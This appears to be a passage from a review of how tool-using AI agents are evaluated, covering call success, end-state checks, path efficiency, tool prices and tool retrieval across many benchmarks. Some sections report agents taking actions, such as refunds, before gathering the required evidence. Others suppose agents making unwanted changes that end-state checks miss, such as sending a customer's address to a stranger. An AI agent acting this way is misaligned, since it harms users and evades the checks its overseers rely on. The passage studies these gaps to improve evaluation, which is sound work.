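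Failed calls can't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 5.68 calls per task. If each call independently had a 99.7% chance of success and a single failed call ruined a task, about 98% of tasks (0.997^5.68) would still have passed. A call counts as successful if the service accepts it, even if it fetches the wrong messages or covers only part of the work. The rate also omits calls that an agent should have made but didn't. GPT-5 failed 71 tasks without making any calls, and none of those failures lowered its call success rate of 92.1%.

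In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to sort an inbox into folders in a fixed order and report the totals. It made 29 calls, created the same three folders twice, and reached the limit of 15 steps while still fetching messages. All six automatic checks passed, because they covered only some of the required conditions. A language-model judge failed the attempt for being incomplete. The simulated mailbox probably contributed to the failure, since its message lists didn't fully reflect the agent's changes and its folder counts never updated.

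This example also shows that a check on stored data may cover only part of the end state. Confirming that a folder exists, for instance, does not confirm that it contains the right messages. Of the 258 automatic checks in EmailBench, 123 search the answer for text, 101 test conditions on the stored data, 32 test whether an item exists, and two concern sent messages. The language-model judge covers some of what these checks miss, but it receives only a shortened record of the calls, and Singh and colleagues haven't compared its verdicts with human ones.

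Flaws in some tasks also make the 33.5% an imperfect measure of ability. Some tasks need tools that the agents didn't have, and others concern a different user from the one whose mailbox the agents could see. Singh and colleagues identified 54 tasks with such problems. Surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed more of these tasks (48.1%) than of the other 152 (28.3%). Lenient grading is a plausible explanation, because 42.6% of the problem tasks rely on the language-model judge alone, against 13.2% of the rest, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Each configuration ran only once, so the results also can't give pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts.

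### How extra calls raise a call score

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) checks both the agent's tool calls and the end state on 1,590 tasks. In each task, the agent watches a short first-person video and helps the person who filmed it. For example, a shopper might point out a bottle and ask the agent to add the cheapest sweet wine from the same region to the cart. Two annotators independently recorded the calls that each task requires.

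Let *R* be the set of required calls and *A* the set of calls the agent made. EgoBench uses these two scores for calls:

- tool success = share of tasks in which *A* contains all of *R*
- micro accuracy = required calls that the agent made / all required calls

Extra calls don't lower tool success or micro accuracy. Suppose the wine task requires two calls, one to search for wines from the region and one to add the cheapest sweet wine to the cart. An agent that searches and then adds all nine wines it finds has made both required calls and eight unwanted ones, yet it passes on tool success and gets 100% for micro accuracy. API-Bank's formula divides by the number of calls the agent made, so the same attempt would get 2/10, or 20%. EgoBench allows up to 200 calls per task, and the human reference solutions never need more than 50, so an agent has room to make many extra calls.

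The end-state check catches the eight extra bottles, because the final cart differs from the one that the reference calls produce. Liu and colleagues require both checks for their main score. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of eight models, the results with a cooperative simulated user were:

| Result | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Made all required calls | 47.08% |
| Reached the right end state | 40.86% |
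| Both | 36.21% |

In 10.87% of the tasks (47.08 − 36.21), the agent made every required call but left the database in the wrong state. That is almost a quarter of the tasks it passed on the call score. Each of these attempts must include at least one unwanted or mistimed change, but the figures don't show how many came from trying everything and how many from a single mistake.

Conversely, in 4.65% of the tasks (40.86% − 36.21%), the agent reached the right state without making all the required calls. This share rose to 11.05% when the user stated the whole request at once. In some of these tasks the agent may have found a shortcut that the annotators hadn't thought of, and in others it may have guessed correctly, but both lead to the same end state.

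### What a correct end state can hide

Lin and colleagues designed the SafeActBench benchmark to detect correct guesses of this kind. Before refunding a charge, for example, an agent should confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. If the agent skips these steps and all three happen to be true, the refund is correct and passes an end-state check. SafeActBench therefore records which facts the agent had obtained before each action and which record they were about.

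In 175 of the 656 cases, the right outcome is to investigate and then do nothing, perhaps because the charge doesn't qualify. Agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of these attempts, depending on the model and the program around it. Because these agents changed nothing, a check of the end state alone would have passed them all. Another 131 cases call for one action. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the attempts in which an agent acted, it did so before it had all the required evidence. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the newer models in the test, acted too early in 38.8% to 50.4% of these attempts. Lin and colleagues don't report how many early actions were right, so the share that an end-state check would miss is unknown.

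They also ran three of the agents again on 43 of the single-action cases, this time with one decisive record unavailable. The agents acted less often than before, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of attempts. Agents that act this often without a decisive record will make some changes they shouldn't, even if they score well on a benchmark where most requests are legitimate.

Other unwanted actions leave no trace in the data that the benchmark compares. EgoBench compares the parts of its database that matter to the task. An agent with wider access could update the right order and also email the customer's address to a stranger, submit a form on an outside website or start a paid service, and the order database would still be correct. Reading private records that the task didn't require wouldn't change it either. The comparison also misses harmful changes that the agent reverses before it stops.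 An agent that deletes a meeting and then recreates it may leave the calendar as expected, even though every guest has received a cancellation.

Logging every action catches more of this. Gurram's program compares the list of successful changes with the expected list, so a deletion followed by a new booking fails even if the calendar ends up the same. But a log covers only the tools the benchmark provides and monitors. If the agent can also reach the open internet or run its own code, the benchmark has to record those actions separately or block them.

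## Path length and path efficiency

One agent can reach the correct end state with three calls and another with thirty. An end-state check gives both full credit, but the longer attempt costs more, keeps the user waiting and gives the agent more chances to change something by mistake. To measure the difference, researchers have compared paths with a reference path, counted calls, and asked people or language models which of two attempts they prefer.

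### Following the reference path

For RestBench, the benchmark built on film and music services, Song and colleagues had people judge whether each attempt fulfilled the request. They also measured the correct path rate, which is the share of tasks where the agent's path is correct. A path is correct if it contains every call of the reference path in the same order, with any number of other calls in between. For the request about the director of today's most trending movie, an agent could fetch the trending list, look up reviews of the top film and then fetch its credits, and its path would still be correct.

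The rule does not limit extra calls. RestBench has 54 film endpoints, and 66 of its 100 film requests have a reference path of two calls. An agent that called all 54 endpoints in turn, and then called them all again, would follow all 66 of those paths. A step limit rules this out in practice, but the correct path rate alone does not measure efficiency.

These are some of the 2023 results, all with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. ReAct is the single-line method that Qin and colleagues write as ReACT. Reflexion lets the model reflect on a failed attempt and try once more. The offline planner writes all its calls before it sees any results. RestGPT is Song and colleagues' method.

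| Requests | Agent | Solved | Correct path | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Offline planner | 29% | 33% | 1.52 |
| Film | ReAct | 44% | 57% | 0.76 |
| Film | Reflexion | 52% | 59% | 1.37 |
| Film | RestGPT | 75% | 79% | 0.55 |
| Music | Offline planner | 14.5% | 36.4% | 1.10 |
| Music | ReAct | 54.5% | 49.1% | 0.31 |
| Music | Reflexion | 59.6% | 61.4% | 1.68 |
| Music | RestGPT | 72.7% | 74.5% | 0.25 |

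On the music requests, ReAct solved more tasks than it completed along the reference path, so it must have solved at least 5.4% of them by another route. That is probably three requests, since the percentages fit 30 and 27 out of 55. The offline planner, by contrast, followed the reference path on 36.4% of the music requests but solved only 14.5%. It can name the right endpoints but, like any single-step agent, has to guess the ids.

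A later paper uses the same name for a different measure. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents*, define the correct path rate as the F1 score between the agent's tools and the reference tools. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's calls that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference calls that the agent made). In its usual form it ignores order. If the reference path is A then B, the two definitions give:

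| Agent's calls | Correct path in RestBench | F1 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Yes | 1.00 |
| A, X, B | Yes | 0.80 |
| B, A | No | 1.00 |
| A | No | 0.67 |

An agent that never completes a path can still get a high average under the second definition. Shi and colleagues report that ReAct with gpt-3.5-turbo had a correct path rate of 71.19% on the film requests, although it solved only 40% of them. The set has 100 requests, so 71.19% can't be a share of requests.

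The Reflexion scores in the same table, 55.00% for film and 50.90% for music, do look like shares of tasks, since they fit 55 out of 100 and 29 out of 57. They may follow the original definition. If so, that could partly explain why Reflexion has the lowest path scores in the table.

Shi and colleagues also report path overlap on ToolBench. Its test requests have no reference paths, so they probably measured overlap against the list of relevant APIs that comes with each request. ToolBench's tree search had a higher overlap than their method (86.43% against 83.33%) but solved fewer requests (66.39% against 72.15%).

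### Counting extra calls

To measure efficiency, Song and colleagues count how many calls an agent makes beyond the length of the reference path, and average this over the tasks it solved:

extra calls = sum over solved tasks of (calls made − calls in the reference path) / number of solved tasks

If an agent finds a route shorter than the reference, the difference for that task is negative and offsets extra calls on other tasks. The average can therefore be zero even when some paths are longer or shorter than their references.

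Leaving out failed tasks has a larger effect. On the film requests, Reflexion solved 52% with an average of 1.37 extra calls, and ReAct solved 44% with an average of 0.76. Reflexion's higher average could come entirely from the eight additional requests it solved. If it solved the same 44 requests as ReAct with the same average of 0.76 extra calls, the other eight would account for about 38 of its roughly 71 extra calls, or 4.7 each, which is plausible for an agent that gets a second try. The averages are equally consistent with Reflexion wasting calls on every request.

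A smaller example makes the problem exact. Four tasks each have a reference path of two calls:

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved, 2 calls | Solved, 2 calls |
| 2 | Solved, 2 calls | Solved, 2 calls |
| 3 (harder) | Failed | Solved, 5 calls |
| 4 (harder) | Failed | Solved, 5 calls |

Agent A averages (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 extra calls, and Agent B averages (0 + 0 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 1.5. Agent A gets the better score even though B solved the same two tasks as efficiently and also solved two more. Comparing the agents only on tasks that both solved would remove this distortion, and both would score zero here. But it would also ignore the harder tasks, where efficiency may differ most.

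### Success weighted by path length

Another measure keeps the failures in. Success weighted by path length gives a failed task zero and a solved task a score between 0 and 1:

score for a solved task = reference length / the larger of reference length and agent's length

The final figure is the average over all tasks. Agent A scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Agent B gets 2/5, or 0.4, for each of the harder tasks, so its average is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7, which reverses the order of the two agents.

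The measure comes from robot navigation. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, a 2018 paper by Peter Anderson and colleagues. In navigation, the task is to reach a goal in a physical or simulated space, and the route taken is compared with the shortest one. A program with a map of the building can calculate the shortest route exactly, and one metre of it is like any other. But a program can't generally calculate the shortest sequence of tool calls exactly, and the calls are not generally alike.

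The formula penalizes extra calls less on longer tasks. Three extra calls reduce the score to 0.4 if the reference has two calls, but only to 0.77 if it has ten. A success always raises the average, however many calls it took. If agent B had needed 100 calls for each of the harder tasks, it would have scored 0.51 and still finished ahead of A. Like the extra-calls average, the formula ignores calls made on failed tasks. A developer who pays for those calls needs a cost per request over all attempts, like the one Zhang and colleagues report in *EcoAct*.

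Agents that behave very differently can also get the same score. Agent A gets 0.5 by solving half the tasks perfectly, but an agent that solved all four at twice the reference length would also get 0.5. Reporting the success rate with the score distinguishes the two agents.

Authors can also invert the ratio of path lengths. If an agent makes five calls and the reference path has two, the ratio is 0.4 with the reference length on top and 2.5 with the agent's length on top. A higher ratio is better in the first version and worse in the second. The name "efficiency ratio" fits both, so readers need to check the formula before comparing papers.

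### ToolBench's win rate

Without reference paths, Qin and colleagues couldn't count extra calls on ToolBench. Their second measure, the win rate, is a preference between two attempts. ChatGPT, as the judge, receives a request and two attempts at it. An attempt that passed beats one that failed. If both passed or both failed, the judge applies six criteria:

- how much of the necessary information the answer contains
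- how accurately the answer describes what the agent did and what failed
- how well it explains the failure, if the request remains unresolved
- how many milestones the agent reached
- how many potentially useful APIs it tried, with more being better
- how few repeated calls it made, if both attempts used the same number of APIs

Suppose one agent gets a forecast from a single weather API, and another calls three weather APIs and gives an equally good answer. If the two tie on the first four criteria, the second agent wins because it tried more APIs. The criterion about repeated calls doesn't apply, because the agents used different numbers of APIs. A count of extra calls would instead rank the second agent lower for its longer path.

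This made some sense on ToolBench, where services often failed and a second source could confirm the first. It is also consistent with the judgments of the human experts who preferred thorough attempts to quick ones. The judge matched human preferences 80.3% of the time, somewhat less often than it matched human pass labels.

In the main results, the opponent is always ChatGPT with the single-line method, and a tie counts as half a win. Claude 2 with the single-line method had a pass rate of only 6.8% but a win rate of 34.4%, and it won 30.7% of the comparisons outright. If the comparisons used the same pass labels, Claude 2 won at least 23.9% of them (30.7 − 6.8) when neither attempt had passed. A win can therefore mean that an attempt failed but was better explained or more thorough than the other failed attempt.

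The two measures can also rank agents differently. ChatGPT with tree search passed more often than GPT-4 with a single line, but their win rates were nearly equal (64.3% and 64.4%). ToolLLaMA with tree search passed slightly more often than ChatGPT with tree search but had a lower win rate (60.0% against 64.3%).

### Whether the reference is the best path

Extra calls and success weighted by path length both treat the reference path as the ideal, but it may only be known to work. For RestBench, six experts wrote the requests and paths, and two more checked that each request was solvable and each path correct. These checks don't establish that a path is the shortest. The reference for the "Love Mariah" playlist has four calls, one of which gets the user's id. An assistant that already had the id from earlier in the conversation could finish in three. It would score −1 extra calls and fail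 the correct-path check, although it did nothing wrong.

Reference paths also assume that every call works. In *GeoAgentBench*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test agents on 53 map and spatial-analysis tasks with 117 tools that actually run. They point out that a sound plan can still fail because two data sets use different coordinate systems or incompatible formats. The agent then has to read the error and adjust, and each correction adds a call. One of their measures compares the parameters of the agent's last attempt with the reference, so it presumably doesn't penalize an agent for correcting itself. A measure that counts extra calls would rate the same agent as less efficient than one that met no errors.

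The count also depends on the agent program. With tree search, for example, it depends on whether the path includes calls on abandoned branches. Leaving them out makes the path look shorter, but the developer still pays for them.

### When calls have different prices

A path with fewer calls isn't necessarily cheaper. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) separates cost from the number of calls by giving every tool a price. An agent has to complete a travel-planning task, such as choosing a restaurant, in a fixed series of steps. Each step has a basic tool with a random price between 15 and 25. Combined tools carry out several consecutive steps in one call, and each costs as much as the basic tools it replaces, plus or minus a small random amount. A path with two calls therefore has the same expected price as a path with five.

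The agent sees all the prices, and a shortest-path algorithm calculates the cheapest path. No single tool can do the whole task. With five steps, that leaves 15 ways to divide the work, and with eight steps it leaves 127. The test set has 381 requests. Results on the five-step version include:

| Model | Average valid calls | Took the cheapest path | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.69 | 95.52% | 92.11% |
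| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.75 | 83.73% | 94.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.62 | 59.84% | 93.58% |
| GPT-4o | 3.36 | 13.65% | 90.29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.18 | 17.32% | 82.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.99 | 9.71% | 63.25% |

Five of the six models gave the right answer in over 80% of the cases that reached the final step, but they differed widely in how often they took the cheapest path. The number of calls doesn't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 made slightly fewer calls than GPT-5 but found the cheapest path much less often, and the two models with the fewest calls also did poorly. Some of Llama's attempts must have stopped early, because it averaged 1.99 calls and every complete path has at least two.

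A model can also take the cheapest path and still give a wrong answer. GPT-5 took the cheapest path more often than it gave the right answer. Qian and colleagues calculate both rates on attempts that reached the final step, so GPT-5 took the cheapest path to a wrong answer in at least 3.4% of those attempts.

On eight-step tasks, GPT-5 took the cheapest path 74.79% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.15%, though both gave the right answer in over 91% of cases. When prices changed during the task, GPT-5's rate of taking the cheapest path fell to 34.91% in the hardest setting. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

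GPT-4o missed the cheapest path on 86% of the tasks but overpaid by only 1.18 on average, or about 1% of a typical total of 100 (five steps at an average price of 20). Excluding attempts with repeated or unneeded calls, it overpaid by 0.23 on average. All 15 paths have nearly the same price because they differ only by the small random amounts added to the combined tools, so the exact-match rate mostly tests whether a model can add up and compare many similar totals. The models found the cheapest path more often when Qian and colleagues increased these random amounts. A developer who cares about spending would learn more from the average overpayment than from the match rate.

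### Extra calls and extra questions

Price also doesn't capture how annoying an agent is to use. Asking a user the same question three times is annoying even if questions are free, while the user may never notice an extra database lookup. Han and colleagues at the ride-hailing company Didi released RideWay in September 2026 to measure the two separately. In its 58 Chinese-language tasks, an agent talks to a simulated user and books or changes rides with 26 tools. They tested 24 models three times on each task. Three language models judged whether each attempt succeeded, and their majority verdict matched a person's on 90.7% of 75 attempts.

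The reference comes from people who did the same work. Annotators played the agent with the same simulated user, and the median numbers of calls and messages became the reference for each task. These medians average 7.5 calls and 9.1 messages. Han and colleagues describe them as anchors, not shortest paths, and the annotators themselves sometimes differed, in the worst case using 16, 19 and 24 calls for one task. Counts below the reference earn no bonus. The score is:

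- 0 for a failed attempt
- 0.8838^(extra calls) × 0.7829^(extra messages) for a successful one

Three extra calls therefore lower a perfect score to 0.69, and three extra messages lower it to 0.48.

Han and colleagues estimated the two penalties from human preferences. Annotators read pairs of successful attempts at the same task, without seeing the counts or the models' names, and chose the one with fewer detours. The team then fitted a standard statistical model of paired comparisons to 320 votes on 44 tasks. On the model's logarithmic scale, an extra message counts 2.01 times as much as an extra call, with a 90% interval from 1.40 to 2.96.

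Extra calls and extra messages both lower the score, as two successful attempts show. In one, the user wanted a ride to a McDonald's, and the agent made five searches based on wrong guesses before using the destination it already had. It also repeated bookings. The attempt had 18 extra calls and no extra messages, and scored about 0.11. In the other, the user twice told the agent to handle an airport pickup itself, but the agent asked about the same address three times. That attempt had seven extra messages and one extra call, and scored about 0.16.

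The team then tested the formula on 80 votes from the other 14 tasks. Annotators expressed a preference in 75 of these, and the formula predicted 78.7% of them correctly. Its accuracy depended heavily on what differed between the two attempts:

| Difference between the two attempts | Pairs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| More than three extra messages | 41 | 100.0% |
| One to three extra messages | 12 | 58.3% |
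| Tool calls only | 22 | 50.0% |

When only the number of tool calls differed, people preferred the attempt with fewer calls 11 times and the one with more calls 11 times. A second annotator labelled 23 pairs of this kind and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them, which suggests that the even split wasn't due to indifference. The formula agreed with the two annotators on only 52.2% and 60.9% of the pairs, so the number of calls was a poor guide to which attempt people considered more efficient.

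The purpose of the calls probably matters more than their number. An agent that checks the travel time to several pickup points makes more calls than one that guesses, but it is more likely to meet the user's conditions. An agent may need to reapply a driver preference after changing an order, but it doesn't need to repeat a call with the same formatting error. The agent in TRAJECT-Bench that fetched every airport's code could have the same number of extra calls as a careful agent that verified one code.

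The score separates models with similar success rates. The model listed as "mimo" had the highest success rate of the 24, at 87.4%, but ranked only tenth on efficiency over the 14 test tasks, mainly because it made extra tool calls. Users may not mind those calls, given the result for pairs that differ only in calls. The ranking is also coarse, because the margins of error of neighbouring models overlap. Most of the preference votes came from one person per pair, and people in other countries or using other services may weigh questions and delays differently.

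### Judging what each call contributed

If counts can't tell a useful call from a wasted one, the alternative is to assess each call. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, a July paper from the company Foam, define the marginal tool utility of a call as:

chance of solving the task with the calls up to and including this one − chance with only the calls before it

A call is useful if the difference is positive. Tool efficiency is the number of useful calls divided by the total number of calls, so the best score is 1. One could estimate the two chances by restarting the agent many times from just before and just after the call. That takes a lot of compute, so Iskandar and Gamez have GPT-5.4 read the record and decide only whether the call helped.

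The test used 25 software-repair tasks and two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some runs, the agents could look for the cause of a bug in the system's logs, the developers' chat and their issue tracker. In others they had only the logs, or none of the three. Each model attempted each task once with each of these three sets of tools, for a total of 150 runs.

| Model | Sources available | Tasks solved | Useful calls / all calls | Mean tool efficiency |
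|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Logs, chat, issues | 8 of 25 | 82 / 204 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Logs only | 9 of 25 | 58 / 87 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None | 6 of 25 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logs, chat, issues | 9 of 25 | 32 / 104 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logs only | 9 of 25 | 23 / 43 | 0.593 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 5 of 25 | – | – |

Removing the chat and the issue tracker cut the number of calls to these sources by more than half and left accuracy about the same. Removing the logs as well reduced the number of tasks solved by three or four out of 25. This fits the judge's ratings, which marked most log queries as useful and most chat and issue queries as not useful. A drop that small is weak evidence on its own, but both models changed in the same direction.

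Tool efficiency rose because the sources with mostly unhelpful results were gone, not because the agents got better at querying the logs. When all three sources were available, 52 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 79 log queries were useful (66%). With only the logs, 58 of 87 were useful (67%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share fell from 55% to 53%.

The definition also undervalues checks that find nothing wrong. Suppose one booking in ten has the wrong pickup point, and a quick lookup would catch it. In the other nine, the lookup only confirms what the agent was already going to do, so restarting the agent from before or after it would give the same result. Those nine lookups have no marginal utility and lower the agent's tool efficiency, although checking every time may be the right policy. In the experiments, the judge often rated a valid query as unhelpful because it returned nothing, but an empty result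 can be useful, for example by ruling out one cause of a bug.

Another limit is that a call that barely helps counts as much as one that solves the task, because the judge records only whether there was a gain. Iskandar and Gamez also applied the method only to the three sources, which agents can read but not change. They left assessing the tools that edit code to future work. In bookings and payments, an unnecessary call that changes something is usually worse than an unnecessary lookup.

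## Labelled tools compared with open retrieval

For most of the ToolBench scores discussed so far, Qin and colleagues gave each agent the APIs from which ChatGPT had written the request, so the agent didn't have to look for tools. This labelled-tool setting, also known as the oracle setting, resembles a product with a dozen fixed tools whose descriptions all fit in the prompt. In an open-retrieval setting, the agent or a separate search component has to find the tools in a large pool, as it would in an assistant connected to thousands of services.

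ToolLLM's search component, called a retriever, runs once, before the agent starts. It converts the request and each API's documentation into lists of numbers (embeddings) and passes on the five APIs whose embeddings are closest to the request's. In API-Bank, the agent writes its own keywords and searches before each call. A single search at the start takes less computation, but it can't use what the agent learns later, such as that a hotel quotes prices in yen when the user wants euros.

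### When the search finds the tools and when it doesn't

An agent's success rate with open retrieval combines two cases:

success rate = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

Here *f* is the share of tasks on which the search finds all the needed tools, *a* is the success rate on those tasks, and *b* is the success rate on the rest. Suppose an agent tries the same 100 tasks in both settings:

| | Tasks | Solved with labelled tools | Solved with retrieved tools |
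|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds the needed tools | 70 | 42 | 35 |
| Search misses at least one | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 38 |

In the formula, *f* is 70%, *a* is 50% and *b* is 10%, which gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%. Of the 22-point gap between the settings, 15 points come from tasks where the search missed a tool. The other 7 come from tasks where the agent had the right tools but also irrelevant ones to choose from.

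Comparing *a* directly with the labelled-tool score of 60% would be a mistake, because the 70 tasks may not be typical. Requests that make the right tool easy to find may also be easier to solve. Both columns of the table use the same tasks, which avoids this problem.

Open retrieval can also score higher, because the search may return an unlabelled tool that works as well as the labelled one, or better. If such tools raised the right-hand column to 49 and 15, the agent would solve 64 tasks with retrieved tools and 60 with labelled ones. A single score for each setting therefore shows only the net effect of missed tools, distracting tools and useful substitutes.

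### How many tools to show

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured whether the search found the right tool separately from whether the model chose it. They pooled 370 functions from BFCL, ranked them for each of 120 requests by matching words, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick exactly one tool from the top of the list:

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Right choice overall |
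|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

In the middle row, a small trained program decided how long each list should be. The 100% in the top row is automatic, because the model had only one tool to pick from.

Converted to counts, the percentages show that the right tool ranked first for 78 requests and second to fifth for another 23. When the list grew from one tool to five, Claude started to get 4 of the 78 wrong but got 14 of the 23 right, a net gain of 10. With a better, embedding-based search method, Claude chose the right tool for only half of the requests where that tool ranked second to fifth.

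Some of these wrong choices may have been harmless. The pool contains functions with names like `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`, and only one counts as right for each request. If two of them do the same job, picking the one that doesn't count lowers the score but wouldn't affect the user. The experiment stops at the choice of tool, so it doesn't show how often wrong choices were harmless.

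Repantis and colleagues also propose a measure that corrects for chance:

bits over random = log₂(observed success / success of a random list of the same length)

A random list of five from 370 tools contains the right one 1.4% of the time. The observed 84.2% is about 62 times as high, or 6.0 bits. The one-tool list does about 240 times as well as chance, or 7.9 bits, so it ranks higher on this measure even though it led to fewer right choices. The measure reflects how selective a search is, which is only part of what a developer needs to know.

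The correction matters most when the pool is small. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) discusses an assistant with 58 tools, of which about four are relevant to a given task. A random selection of 40 tools would include at least one relevant tool 99.3% of the time, so a search that returns 40 tools and achieves 99% is no better than chance. Finding at least one relevant tool is also a weak standard for tasks that need several. The same random selection would include all four only 21.5% of the time.

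### Distraction or a tight budget

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, measured the effect of a longer tool list while keeping everything else fixed. They ran 21 configurations of models and programs on synthetic office tasks. The list always included the needed tools, and the others were similar tools for the wrong workspace, region or collection. When the list grew from 8 tools to 128, the average success rate fell by 12.3 points in runs where the program removed the extra tools once the agent had called a needed one, and by 17.5 points in runs where the full list stayed visible.

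Most of this loss came from a limit on output rather than from distraction. The program ended an attempt if any response ran past 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and some models reached that limit while reasoning about the long list of tools. Of the 411 attempts with 128 tools that ended this way, 391 ended before the agent had called a tool. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six configurations that hit it most often, the loss shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. In the original runs, the eight configurations that never hit the limit had changed by less than 3 points.

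Allowing longer responses would have recovered most of the loss for the affected models, but a developer who saw only the 12.3-point fall might shorten the list instead. Some loss may remain even with longer responses, since one configuration, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lost 18.1 points although it almost never hit the length limit.

Models recover less easily when a needed tool is missing. In another part of the study, retrievers picked 16 functions from a pool of 2,048. A retriever that compared the words of the request with each function's description included all the needed tools 19.4% of the time. One that first chose a service and then ranked its tools did so 77.8% of the time. The benchmark counts every miss as a failure, so no model could have scored above 19.4% with the word-matching retriever.

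### Recall, NDCG and incomplete labels

Researchers usually score a retriever by comparing its results with the labelled tools, without running an agent. Two common measures are recall and NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). Recall at *k* is the share of the labelled tools that appear among the top *k* results:

recall at *k* = labelled tools in the top *k* / all labelled tools

NDCG also takes the order into account. A labelled tool at rank *i* earns 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The total is then divided by the highest total possible, with all the labelled tools at the top:

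NDCG at *k* = points for the retriever's top *k* / points for an ideal top *k*

Suppose a user wants a weather forecast and a hotel in Lisbon, and the labels list one forecast tool and one hotel tool. The retriever ranks a different forecast tool first, the labelled hotel tool second, and three irrelevant tools after them. Recall at 5 is 1/2, or 50%, and NDCG at 5 is 0.63 / 1.63, or 0.39. If the unlabelled forecast tool works just as well, the retrieved tools are enough to fulfil the request. Accepting that tool in place of the labelled one would raise both scores to their maximum.

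ToolBench's labels are especially likely to omit tools that could serve a request as well as the labelled ones. ChatGPT chose the relevant APIs for each request from the handful it had been shown, so it could not label equivalents among the rest of the 16,464. *STUN-Bench* (2026) reports an audit of 50 labels for ToolBench's single-tool requests, in which 23 were incomplete and one was wrong. In 10 cases, another tool served the request at least as well as the labelled one. The reviewers saw only the five tools whose descriptions best matched each request, so 10 is probably an undercount.

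*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) measures how much incomplete labels affect scores. Adding equivalent tools to the labels of an existing benchmark raised NDCG at 10 for all eight retrievers tested, by 6.5 points on average. Some rise was expected because the new labels accept more answers, but the gain ranged from 4.6 points for one retriever to 8.5 for another. Two retrievers a few points apart could therefore swap ranks once the labels were complete.

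Incomplete labels can also make a retriever look better than it is. In 17 of the 50 cases in the STUN-Bench audit, the labelled tool could serve only part of the request. A retriever that returned just that tool would have perfect recall, but the agent would still lack something it needed.

### What ToolRet found

The largest comparison of retrievers here is ToolRet, from *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools come from more than 30 existing datasets. The best embedding model tested, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.8 out of 100 on NDCG at 10. Its top ten results included every labelled tool for only 32% of requests.

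ToolLLM's own retriever had scored far higher on ToolBench, with an NDCG at 5 of 84.9 against 17.0 for word matching. But Qin and colleagues had trained it on requests and labels that ChatGPT produced in the same way as the test set. The 84.9 and the lower score reported earlier come from different requests and pools of tools, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much a retriever loses on unfamiliar material. It still suggests that a high score on ToolBench is weak evidence about other collections of tools.

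Shi and colleagues say the scores are low because requests share few words with the descriptions of the tools they need, and because most retrievers were trained for a different task, finding documents that answer a question. Missing labels probably contribute too. Merging more than 30 datasets puts many similar tools into one pool, but each request keeps only the labels from its original dataset. Shi and colleagues argue that the labelled tool is usually still the most suitable one, since similar tools often differ in detail. For instance, a news search that can filter by language is better for finding articles in Chinese than one that can't. This is true of some requests, but the STUN-Bench audit found several for which it isn't.

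Scores improved when the retriever also received a short instruction describing the kind of tool to look for; NV-Embed-v1's rose from 33.8 to 42.7. GPT-4o could see the labelled tools when it wrote these instructions, so they contain hints that a user wouldn't provide. An agent that writes its own search query might supply some of the same information, but it would first have to work out what it needs.

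Shi and colleagues also tested the effect on agents. On ToolBench's single-tool requests, GPT-3.5 had a pass rate of 50.6% with tools from a widely used retriever, 11.4 points lower than with the labelled tools. They used ToolBench's official pass rate. If their version of it still gave credit for requests that the judge considered unsolvable, the share of requests actually solved could have fallen by more than 11.4 points.

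### Why ToolLLaMA did better with retrieved tools

In 2023, Qin and colleagues found almost the opposite. ToolLLaMA with tree search passed 66.7% of requests with the labelled tools and 67.3% with the five APIs that their retriever picked from the whole pool. Its win rate also rose, from 60.0% to 63.1%. One would expect the agent to do worse with the retriever, which might not supply the right tools.

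The difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that retrieval helped, but surprisingly, retrieval did not seem to lower scores either. With 1,100 requests, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the retrieved tools scored higher on three of the six test sets and lower on the other three.

Qin and colleagues argue that this happens because many labelled APIs have similar alternatives that work better, and their retriever finds them. The 10 cases in the STUN-Bench audit make this explanation plausible. The labelled lists may also have been more distracting than the retrieved ones, because a labelled list for a multi-tool request could contain up to 15 APIs, while the retriever always supplied five.

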